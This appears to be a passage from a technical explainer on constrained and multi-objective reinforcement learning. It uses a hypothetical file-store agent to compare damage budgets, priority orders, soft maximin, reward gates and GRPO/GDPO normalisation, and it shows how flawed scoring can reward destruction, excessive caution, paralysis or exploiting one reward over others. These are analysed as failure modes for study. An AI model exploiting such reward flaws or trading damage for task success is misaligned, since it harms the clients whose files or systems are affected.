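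### Aiming for zero

Wagner and colleagues tested a budget of zero on Safety Gymnasium, the extended version of Safety Gym that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium*. The method from Wagner and colleagues addresses a fault in CPO. When no policy within reach meets the limit, CPO ignores the task and reduces damage as fast as possible, often by avoiding risky situations altogether. A filing agent that sometimes deletes things in a certain folder could stop opening that folder and so never learn to work there safely.

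SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible reduction in damage, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the task reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with finitely many states and actions, damage still falls to the lowest achievable level and reward reaches the highest value possible at that level.

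These are the results for a small robot moving to a series of goals among many hazards, averaged over five runs. "Safe reward" counts the reward from any episode with a violation as zero, much like a clean-success rate.

| Method | Reward | Damage | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
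| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |

None of the four came close to zero damage. SB-TRPO's average of 18 would satisfy the usual budget of 25, even though about a third of its episodes contained a violation. TRPO with a multiplier had nearly the same average, but its violations occurred in fewer episodes, with roughly 80 unsafe steps in each unsafe episode, against 56 for SB-TRPO. An evaluator who only compared average damage with the budget would have missed this difference.

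SB-TRPO did better on easier tasks, where 98% to 100% of episodes had no violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed, because even methods designed to stay within the limit did not always do so on the harder tasks. They also assume that training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

In a further test, they gave the older methods a budget of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without getting much more reward. A generous budget can therefore lead to more damage with almost no extra reward, so a designer should try a lower budget before assuming that the task needs a higher one.

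### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers can train language models under the same kind of constraint. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. If people give one overall verdict, a helpful but dangerous answer and a harmless refusal can end up with similar scores. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues had people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the first set of comparisons and a "cost model", which measures harm, on the second. The language model then learned to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit, using a multiplier that weighted harm and was adjusted during training.

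Separating the two scores shows which one changed, but harmful and harmless answers can still cancel out within the harm score. The harm model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. A limit of zero rules out all damage only if damage scores are never negative. One remedy is to count every harmless answer as zero before averaging. The ten answers then average 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

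More recent work keeps the constraint but changes the algorithm. Agnihotri's thesis presents MOPO, a method that maximises one objective while holding the others above adjustable thresholds. A minimum for harmlessness is the same as a maximum for harm with the sign reversed. MOPO calculates each update from a formula, and according to the thesis it works on models with billions of parameters and isn't very sensitive to its settings. One of the tests is a helpful-assistant task, in which Agnihotri varies the harmlessness threshold and compares the resulting trade-offs with those of other methods.

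With any algorithm, a threshold on average harmlessness allows a few very harmful answers if the rest score well. A developer who uses one should also report the share of harmful answers and the average score of the worst 1%, preferably as judged by people or by a harm model not used in training.

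## Priority orders, thresholds and gates

A budget for average damage can still allow an occasional disaster. A company can instead score each episode so that success makes up for only a little damage, or for none. Several rules do this without using a weighted sum. They avoid some of its faults but have others, which appear in their rankings of the five file-store episodes.

### Damage first

A lexicographic order ranks episodes by least damage, breaks ties by most progress, and breaks any remaining ties by lowest cost. P, Q and T did no damage, so they rank first, in order of progress. R did less damage than S, so the full ranking is P, Q, T, R, S. The company doesn't need to choose weights, and no amount of progress can offset any additional damage.

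Using a priority order still means choosing which axis comes first. If the order is progress, damage, cost, the ranking becomes P, R, S, Q, T. An agent that destroys the whole store then beats one that carefully does 60% of the job.

Putting damage first lets even a trace of damage outweigh any success. Suppose an agent files every document but loses one of the 2,000 other files, an old draft that nobody needed. Its damage is 0.0005, so it ranks below the harmless failure T and below an agent that never started. When the damage is only a risk, even a tiny difference in risk decides the choice, which is why no single utility can represent such an order.

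### Ignoring damage below a tolerance

A thresholded order treats all damage up to some tolerance as zero. It replaces each damage score with the excess

max(damage − tolerance, 0)

and then ranks the episodes as before. With a tolerance of 0.1, the five episodes keep the order P, Q, T, R, S. But the agent that lost one draft now counts as harmless, and its completed job puts it above Q and T.

Damage below the tolerance doesn't affect the ranking. If the company sets the tolerance at 0.5, R has no excess damage. It ties with P on progress and costs less, so the ranking is R, P, Q, T, S, and R comes first despite losing half the store. Even a tolerance of 0.1 allows the agent to lose 199 files to save a little money.

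The company can prevent that particular trade by comparing the original damage scores after progress and before cost. With a tolerance of 0.5, this returns P to first place and drops R to second. But an agent can still rank higher by losing files to make more progress. At a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that finishes the job and loses 199 files beats one that does 99% of the job and loses none. The ranking also changes abruptly at the tolerance, where losing 200 files counts as harmless but losing 201 ranks below doing nothing.

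An order can also cap how much progress counts. If the company needs only 60% of the documents in place and counts anything above that as 0.6, P and Q tie on progress. Q then ranks higher because it cost less, and the agent has no reason to spend money on the remaining 40%.

### Low-impact agents in toy worlds

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested lexicographic orders on agents meant to do a task while disturbing little else. Each agent received a task reward and a separate impact reward. The researchers compared agents using several selection rules based on these orders with an ordinary agent that learned from a single reward. Like Leike and colleagues, they judged the results by a hidden performance score.

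Their impact reward is "potential-based". Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, which is lower the more the state has been disturbed. The impact reward for a step is the change in potential:

impact reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel when these rewards are summed, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. An agent that makes a mess and cleans it up therefore ends with no penalty.

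One of the test worlds shows why this helps. The agent can reach its goal through a long corridor in 10 moves, or through some doors in 6 moves if it leaves them open and 8 if it closes them. It loses a point per move, so it earns 2 more points of visible reward by leaving the doors open, but the hidden score includes a 10-point deduction for an open door. If potential falls by 1 when a door opens and rises by 1 when it closes, the corridor and the closed-door route both end with an impact of zero. An agent that puts impact first then chooses between them on task reward and takes the 8-move route, as the designers wanted.

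The BreakableBottles world is harder. An agent has to carry two bottles along a row of five squares. It earns 25 points per delivery and loses a point per step. If it carries both bottles at once, each of the three middle squares brings a 10% chance of dropping one, or about 27% for the whole trip. A dropped bottle breaks, which takes 50 points off the hidden score. The safe solution is to make two trips.

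The thresholded order could find such solutions, but agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful while learning. An agent that picks up both bottles while exploring can't finish the job without risking a breakage. If every way of finishing exceeds the tolerance, a rule that puts impact first favours standing still, however many points the agent loses. The problem fades as the agent explores less and stops picking up both bottles.

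A filing agent could freeze in the same way halfway through moving a directory. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest that it may sometimes be useful, since it marks a good moment to ask a person. That is reasonable if waiting is safe, but a half-finished move may leave files missing while the agent waits.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that noisy estimates cause problems for non-linear selection rules. For example, suppose two methods never do any damage, but the agent's estimates from limited experience are 0.0003 for one and 0.0001 for the other. A strict order that puts damage first picks the second method, even if that method never finishes a job. In a weighted sum with a damage weight of 10, these errors would change the totals by only 0.003 and 0.001. A tolerance of 0.1 removes the problem for these two methods, but if a method's true damage is close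 to 0.1, a small error can still determine whether the agent considers it safe.

### Making each further loss count for more

A company can avoid cliffs by using a smooth curve. The starting point is the maximin rule, which scores an episode by its worst axis. Soft maximin gives the worst axis most of the influence but still takes account of the others. Smith and colleagues wanted an agent that cares more about avoiding losses than about making gains, without becoming paralysed whenever every option involves a trade-off. Their main version passes each axis through the function

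f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) if x is 0 or below

and adds up the results. Gains bring diminishing returns, while losses count for more and more as they grow.

For the file store, x is progress on one axis and minus damage on the other. The table omits cost and compares this function with two similar ones. The strict minimum is the lower of progress and safety (1 − damage). The squared rule subtracts the square of damage from progress.

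| Episode | Strict minimum | Soft maximin | Squared damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, careful success | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Q, careful partial work | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| R, success, half the other files lost | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| S, success, all the other files lost | 0 | −1.03 | 0 |
| T, harmless failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soft maximin scores S well below T. Losing the first half of the other files lowers the score by 0.65 points, and losing the second half lowers it by another 1.07. Under the other two rules, S and T tie again. Both have a zero on one axis, so the other axis makes no difference under the strict minimum. Multiplying progress by safety has the same fault, although it did select the compromise that no weighted sum could reach. The squared rule also ranks R above Q, because squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller.

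Soft maximin's weakness is that it is sensitive to units. Multiplying every axis by 10 leaves the rankings of a weighted sum unchanged, but under soft maximin it moves R from just above T to about 145 points below it. If the company scores each episode before averaging, then on the original scale it accepts a 40% risk of total loss in return for a clean success, and on the new scale it accepts a risk of only about one in 9,200. The choice of scale therefore acts as a weight, so soft maximin needs the indifference test as much as a weighted sum does.

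The curve may also have the wrong shape. The company in the earlier example of utilities minded the first half of the loss much more than the second, so a function that penalizes the second half more would be wrong for it.

#### Soft maximin against a threshold

Smith and colleagues report that a soft maximin agent, which makes this kind of flexible trade-off, solved BreakableBottles faster than an agent with a threshold. Their fuller experiments trained agents for 5,000 episodes in four of the low-impact worlds, with 100 repetitions. By the end, both agents chose equally well in three of the worlds, so they differed mainly during training. In some BreakableBottles runs, the threshold agent's task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, while the soft maximin agent kept improving on both axes.

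This matters if the agent learns where its mistakes do real damage. But the threshold agent did better overall than soft maximin in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping the box against a wall.

The researchers also multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. They expected the threshold to perform badly because it had been tuned to one scale. When they changed the scale of the impact reward, soft maximin did better in 5 of the 16 cases and worse in 2, which weakly supports that prediction. Rounding the agent's estimates to coarse steps made soft maximin learn worse in BreakableBottles. This suggests that its advantage there came from responding to small changes that a threshold hides.

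The squared rule did worse than a plain sum. It assumes the impact score is never positive, but a potential-based reward is positive when the agent repairs something. Closing a door earns +1, and the rule turns this into −1, so it penalizes the agent for both opening and closing the door.

A test in which agents had to balance food, drink and gold showed how excessive caution hurts performance. One agent used the curve 1 − exp(−x) for gains as well as losses, so its score for gold could never exceed 1. When the researchers raised the value of gold to 16 times its starting level, this agent spent only 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it. The agent that used the logarithm for gains spent about 258 steps collecting gold and gave up little food or drink. In the file store, a ceiling like this would give the agent almost no reason to finish a large job once it had done a modest part of it.

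### Gates that bring the tie back

A gate rewards progress only if damage is within a limit. Gates are popular because they are easy to understand. The simplest version gives an episode its progress score if damage is at most 0.1 and zero otherwise. Under this rule, P scores 1, Q scores 0.6, and R, S and T score 0.

This restores the tie that made the first weighted sum a poor record, and the tie now includes R. Losing 11% of the files scores the same as losing all of them, so once an agent has passed the limit, destroying the rest doesn't lower its score. Training also suffers, because if an untrained agent always exceeds the limit, every attempt scores zero and the agent can't learn from the scores to lose fewer files.

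This seemingly strict gate does even worse on the indifference test, because it scores both harmless failure and destruction 0. Any chance of a clean success therefore gives acting a higher average score than doing nothing, however likely destruction is. For example, a method that destroys 99 stores in 100 and tidies the last one perfectly averages 0.01, while leaving every store alone averages 0.

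To fix this, episodes over the damage limit have to score below harmless failure, and more damage has to score lower. Such an episode could score −1 − damage. R then gets −1.5 and S gets −2, and the ranking is P, Q, T, R, S. This scoring still makes a one-in-three risk of total loss acceptable. To lower the accepted risk to one in 10,000, total loss has to score −9,999. Scoring every episode over the limit at −9,999 × damage does this and keeps R and S far apart. Damage within the limit still doesn't lower the score unless the company also deducts something for it.

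#### Multiplying the whole reward

Another fault appears when a gate multiplies the whole reward, including its deductions. Suppose the reward is the file-store score, which is 1 or 0, times (progress − 0.1 × cost). T did no harm, so its gate is 1. It made no progress and loses 0.02 for cost, which makes its reward −0.02. S destroyed everything, so its gate is 0, which cancels its cost deduction and makes its reward 0. T therefore ranks last, below S.

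In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with an arm in a simulation of the moon. Their method multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, where δ is zero while the robot stays within its limits. If the robot violates a soft limit, such as a maximum speed, δ grows with the size of the violation, up to 0.25. If it violates a hard limit, such as by falling over, δ is 1. The same factor reduces all later rewards in the episode.

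Suppose the robot earns 0.2 in one step for its task and loses 0.5 for using too much power, a total of −0.3. If it also breaks a soft limit and δ is 0.25, the total becomes −0.225. If it breaks a hard limit, the total is 0. Breaking a limit therefore shrinks the penalty. Broken limits and high power use tend to occur together, because violent movements cause both.

The violation raises the step's score only if the total was negative. With a task reward of 1, the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Even then, the penalty for power shrinks by a quarter. At a hard limit it disappears, so the robot has no reason to prefer a small excess of power to a large one.

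Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by allowing no negative terms. They give the robot a reward of exp(−power/μ), where μ is a fixed scale, instead of deducting points for power. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power use rises, so multiplying it by 1 − δ can never increase it. The trained robot broke no hard limits, and it spent up to ten times less time violating soft ones than a robot trained without constraints. That comparison tests the whole set of constraints, so it doesn't show how much the positive rewards contributed.

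The table applies the same idea to the file store by replacing the deduction of 0.1 × cost with a reward of 0.1 × (1 − cost). The limit on damage is 0.1 in every column.

| Episode | Gate on progress | Gate on progress − 0.1 × cost | Gate on progress + 0.1 × (1 − cost) | Progress, or −1 − damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
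| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| T | 0 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |

With only positive terms, T ranks above R and S, but the lead is small, and a harmless failure that used the whole budget would tie with them. Under this rule, an agent would also accept a 93% risk of total loss for a chance at a clean success that costs as little as T. Positive terms stop the gate from rewarding damage, but the gate still deters damage only weakly. They also need care when an agent controls how long it works. The robot's episodes always last ten seconds, but a filing agent that earned a positive reward at every step could earn more by taking longer.

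Developers also use gates on language models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up safety rules before answering. The reward adds points for safe and helpful answers, subtracts 0.4 for each faulty look-up, and multiplies the result by two checks. One check sets the reward to zero if the model invents a rule and presents it as one it looked up. A safe refusal that cites an invented rule scores 0, the same as a dangerous answer to a harmful request.

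The training still worked well by the paper's measures. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe answers across five safety benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 99.0%, and wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.1% to 4.3%. This evidence doesn't show that the gate caused the improvements, because the researchers also changed the training examples, added the look-up tool and altered the size of the training updates.

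### Average outcomes or single episodes

Anyone who uses a non-linear rule has to say whether it applies to the average outcome or to each episode. If u is the rule and **G** is the vector of returns for one episode, applying the rule to the average gives u(E[**G**]), the scalarised expected return (SER). Applying it to each episode and then averaging gives E[u(**G**)], the expected scalarised return (ESR). With a gate, the two can give very different results. Suppose an agent finishes ten jobs, one per episode, but wipes out one of the ten stores. Average progress is 1 and average damage is 0.1, so under a gate with a damage limit of 0.1, the averages get a full score of 1. If the same gate is applied to each episode, with a score of −9,999 for a total loss, the average score is −999.

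Whether to apply a rule to each episode or to the average depends on who bears the results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own outcome and gets no benefit from a good average. A commuter who makes the same trip every day may be content to balance time, money and comfort over a month, but on the day of an important meeting, only that day's trip matters. A client who has lost files gets no benefit from a good average either, so the rule for damage to a file store should apply to each episode.

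Whether averaging comes before or after scoring also matters for soft maximin, which uses a curve rather than a gate. If each episode has a 10% risk of total loss, averaging first gives damage of 0.1, which the curve turns into −0.11. Applying the curve first gives −1.72 in one episode out of ten, an average of −0.17. With every axis multiplied by 10, averaging first gives −1.7, while applying the curve first gives about −2,200.

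A designer can also apply the curve to the reward at each step, but then damage spread over several steps is penalised less than the same damage done at once. An agent that loses a tenth of the files in each of ten steps gets −1.05 in total, while an agent that loses them all at once gets −1.72. Smith and colleagues list the choice between transforming rewards and transforming estimates of future returns as an open question. Their agents in the toy worlds transformed the estimates, which are averages, so we can learn little from those results about rules applied to single episodes.

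### Why the agent may need its rewards after training

An agent that optimises a non-linear score for each episode often has to know how the episode has gone so far. In Vamplew and Foale's example, where chance picks the first reward, (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the smaller total is the score, an agent that remembers that reward gets 4 every time. An agent that sees only the current state, which is the same after either reward, can't do this. If it picks (0, 4) in the second step with probability q, it ends with (4, 4) with probability

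0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is, and otherwise scores 0. Its average is therefore 2, and no further training can raise it.

The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds the sum of the rewards so far to what the agent observes. The agent therefore still needs its rewards after deployment, which Vamplew and Foale say earlier research had missed. An ordinary agent with a single reward doesn't need them once its policy is fixed, provided its environment doesn't change.

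Measuring damage in a live system may be easy for software, because the program that measured it in training can often run there too. It is harder for robots, because a laboratory may score a clothes-folding robot with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment, but a customer's home has neither. Even if somebody installs the equipment, it can fail, and the robot then cannot follow its policy even though its own camera still works.

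This problem doesn't arise if the environment is fully predictable or if all rewards come at the end. In a predictable environment, the agent has always collected the same rewards by the time it reaches a given state, so the state already contains that information. Some learning methods still use the running total to choose actions in such an environment.

When the real rewards are unavailable, developers can train a model to predict them from what the agent observes. This is easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the training environment provides the correct answers. But the predictions can leave out information the agent needs. In the example, the model learns that the first step's average reward is (2, 2) and predicts that every time. An agent trained on real rewards has never seen a running total of (2, 2) and can't work out from it which reward it received, so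 its average drops back to 2.

Vamplew and Foale then add a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should take the gamble and score 4, while one that will have only predictions should take the safe route and score 3. They therefore recommend that developers who expect to lose the reward signal build the predictive model first and train the agent with it from the start.

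The same thing can happen in a file store. Suppose the limit on damage is 0.1 and a fast bulk command has an even chance of losing nothing or a tenth of the other files. An agent with a damage meter can use the command once, check the result, and switch to a careful method if any files were lost. An agent whose model gives the average loss of 0.05 every time can't tell whether any were. If it uses the command twice on different folders, it has a 25% chance of losing a fifth of the files. An agent with a better model could avoid this by inspecting the folders afterwards, which was impossible in the earlier example because both rewards led to the same state.

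A live damage meter also makes a badly designed gate more dangerous. If the gate sets the score to zero whenever damage exceeds the limit, an agent whose meter is over the limit at 0.11 can learn that further damage won't lower its score. If the score instead keeps falling as damage rises, the agent still has a reason to protect the remaining files.

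## Training language models on several rewards

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually add them up and compare the totals of a few rollouts. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at the task, often between 4 and 16.
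2. A program scores each attempt and adds up its rewards.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total from each total.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the totals, which measures how widely they are spread.

The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect. Methods such as PPO train a second network to predict how well a rollout should go, while GRPO uses the group's average reward, which takes less compute.

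Suppose a group consists of the destructive success S and the harmless failure T, with equal weights on progress and damage. Their totals are equal, so both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the difference between destroying a client's files and leaving them alone. If we add the clean success P to the group and ignore cost, P gets an advantage of 1.15, while S and T both get −0.58. The model learns to imitate P, but training discourages S and T equally.

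In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this while training models to write image captions. If the other rollouts in a group stay the same, a rollout's advantage under GRPO depends only on the total of its scores, so any two sets of scores with the same total have the same effect on training.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, proposed normalising each reward before adding. For reward k, the program first calculates a separate advantage within the group:

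Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

It then applies the weights and adds the results:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

The last step uses the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts:

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The batch step stops advantages from growing when developers add more rewards. Without it, some of the paper's training runs failed to converge.

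The paper's main example has two rollouts, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. This is because dividing by the spread in a group of two leaves only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. With GDPO, totals of 0 and 1 give −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41, so a rollout that earns both rewards has twice the effect.

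Normalising each reward separately also means that the choice of units doesn't matter. Recording damage as a number of files instead of a share of a store multiplies both the differences and their spread by the same number, so the normalised scores don't change. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed a similar method, because adding the raw rewards first gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most, and a model can exploit that reward at the expense of the others.

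An auditor can look for this choice in the training configuration. For TRL, a widely used training library, Roitman gives the GDPO setting as `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"`.

### A hand check with the file store

Liu and colleagues don't test whether their method stops the reward for success from offsetting the penalty for damage. The figures below are calculated from their published formula, before the batch step, with the damage reward set to the negative of the damage score.

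In a group of two rollouts, S and T, the progress scores of 1 and 0 normalize to 0.71 and −0.71, and the damage rewards of −1 and 0 normalize to −0.71 and 0.71. With equal weights, each rollout's rewards still sum to zero.

The same thing happens in an example that Liu and colleagues use to support their method. Three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but this is true only before the rewards are combined. Normalized separately, the rewards become (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), and the next line of the paper's formula adds them to give (0, 0, 0). With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever every rollout in a group has the same total, because a rollout that scores higher than another on one reward must score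 lower by the same amount on the other.

Larger groups can separate S from T, but sometimes in the wrong direction:

| Group | P, clean success | S, destructive success | T, harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, T | 1.15 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| P, S, T, T | 1.37 | −0.63 | −0.37 |
| P, S, S, T | 1.37 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

In the last row, training discourages the harmless failure more than the destruction. Dividing by the spread gives more influence to the score that varies less, and in this group progress varies less than damage. With a weight of 1 on progress, T ranks above S only when

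w₂ > spread of damage / spread of progress

The spreads change from group to group, so the same weight can favour S for one prompt and T for another. In groups of 16 where progress and damage are always 0 or 1, the ratio of the spreads never exceeds about 2.1, so a damage weight above that keeps T ahead of S in all of them.

#### A trace of damage

Separate normalisation also removes information about how serious the damage was. Suppose one of two rollouts finishes the job but loses 1% of the other files, while the second does nothing. The damage rewards of −0.01 and 0 become −0.71 and 0.71, the same values as if the first rollout had lost all the other files. With equal weights, the damage penalty cancels the reward for success, and the two rollouts score equally. GRPO would have compared totals of 0.99 and 0 and favoured the first rollout.

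Changing the damage weight doesn't help in a group of two. If the weight is above 1, finishing the job but losing a single file scores worse than doing nothing. If it is below 1, finishing the job scores better even if the agent destroys the whole store.

The effect can be stronger in larger groups. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts finish the job, but one of the 8 also loses an old draft from a store of 2,000 other files. That rollout's normalised damage reward is −3.75, however small the loss. Its advantage is −2.78, compared with −0.72 for each harmless failure and 1.22 for each clean success. GRPO would give it almost the same advantage as a clean success.

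If the damage meter was wrong and the draft was never missing, the agent learns from an error that normalisation has magnified. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO. When rewards within a group vary little, dividing by their spread makes updates noisier. Halving the spread quadruples the paper's lower bound on the noise, if nothing else changes. The constant ε is too small to help much here. A developer could set a larger minimum for the divisor, based on the smallest loss that matters to the company.

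The batch step can't fix any of these problems. Each group's separate advantages average to zero, so their batch average is also zero, and the step only divides them by a positive number. This division leaves an advantage of zero unchanged, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proves that it preserves the sign of every advantage.

### Experiments with GDPO

The published experiments concern correctness, formatting and length rather than damage. Liu and colleagues trained models to call tools, using 4,000 examples with four rollouts each. One reward ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model called the right tools with the right details. The other was 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on a separate benchmark, averaged over five training runs.

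| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO helped both models, though the larger one gained less. The second row shows a simpler remedy, which is to leave out the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then produce larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1, but the model never learned the format.

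In the mathematics experiments, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Length is a cost rather than damage, but limiting it can conflict with success in a similar way. Models trained with GRPO and GDPO both learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. With the smallest model, correctness later recovered under GDPO but began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

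On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, all three models were more accurate when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. They were still less accurate than the untrained models, which usually wrote far more than 4,000 tokens. On easier problems, models trained with GRPO were slightly more accurate in several comparisons, but those trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all of them.

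GDPO also worked with three rewards. On coding problems from CodeContests, both methods passed 65.6% of tests on average. With GDPO, 15.8% of answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 19.3% for the other method, and 2.5% of programs crashed or failed to compile, compared with 3.9%.

### Weights and gates for an easy reward

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length so that the training of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, would prioritize correctness. They also tried a gate, which gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows some of the results on AIME. Before this training, the model had an accuracy of 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

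| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Without gate | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Without gate | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| With gate | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| With gate | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| With gate | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

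Halving the weight on the brevity reward barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Writing a short answer is much easier than solving a competition problem, so even a small reward was enough to make the model keep its answers short.

The gate had a much larger effect. With GDPO and a weight of 1, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The company has to decide whether 4.6 points of accuracy are worth having more answers over the limit. Liu and colleagues add that weights work more predictably with a gate, because lowering the weight steadily produces more long answers. This holds for GRPO on AIME, but with GDPO the share jumps to 31.9% at a weight of 0.75 and then hardly changes.

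#### Which reward should depend on the other?

Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one. This advice could be dangerous when applied to damage. Leaving files alone is easier than tidying them, so a developer who follows it might reward harmlessness only when the agent finishes the job. The table compares this rule with the opposite one, which rewards finishing the job only when the agent does no damage. Each reward is worth 1.

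| Outcome | Harmlessness counts only after success | Success counts only without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 2 | 2 |
| Destructive success | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless failure | 0 | 1 |
| Destructive failure | 0 | 0 |

The first gate gives a higher reward for destruction than for harmless failure, and the second corrects this order. The second still makes a 50% risk of destruction worth taking for a clean success, so it needs the indifference test too. It also gives the model an easy reward for doing nothing, and the length experiment suggests the model may collect that reward first.

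*What Broke & Why* (2026), a log of practical lessons from training language models, similarly recommends that extra rewards depend on correctness. None of the four versions of GDPO it describes did better than the earlier method, a single gated reward. One version crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the log is weak evidence against GDPO itself. The recommendation makes sense for style or brevity, but a damage penalty should apply whether or not the agent succeeds.

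### Later comparisons and repairs

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent benefits from separate normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a small model on two rewards and changed only the order of adding and normalising. Accuracy stayed near its peak when the rewards were normalised first, but drifted down when they were added first. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026), GDPO raised accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2%. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found little difference on science questions for two of its three models, with overall scores of 63.3 for GDPO and 63.2 for GRPO on one model, and 68.0 and 68.7 on the other.

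Several newer methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts them by stage, because one reward may reach its ceiling while another is still improving. *Learn What's Left* shifts weight towards rewards that the model hasn't yet mastered. This could save effort on formatting, but it looks risky for damage. A well-behaved agent already earns nearly the full reward for harmlessness, so the method would reduce the penalty for destroying a store.

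*GD²PO* (2026) tries to reduce the cancellation that remains in GDPO by filtering out rollouts whose separate advantages strongly conflict. The destructive success S is such a rollout because its advantage is positive for progress and negative for damage. If the filter removes it, training neither encourages nor discourages the destruction, and the company would lose the example it most wants its agent to learn from.

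*CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards and can be combined with GDPO, though the paper does not claim that the combination always helps. In the version it derives, the adjustment multiplies every GDPO advantage in a batch by the same number, so S and T would still tie at zero.

Roitman also describes GOPO, a method that uses only the ranking of the rollouts. This suits reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, since their exact scores may mean little. The exact number does matter for a measured loss of files, because it shows how much the client has lost.

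*AesCode* (2026) trains a model to write code for visual designs, using seven rewards that don't all apply to every rollout. The program marks which rewards apply to each rollout, calculates each reward's mean and spread from only the rollouts where it applies, and averages the applicable advantages. For a file-store agent, a broken damage meter should not count as "not applicable", because training would then reward the agent's successes with no penalty for damage.

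### Constraints inside GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) combines GRPO with the Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty on violations while they exceed their limit. The method records a violation as 1 and no violation as 0, so a developer can state the limit as a rate, such as violations in at most 1% of attempts.

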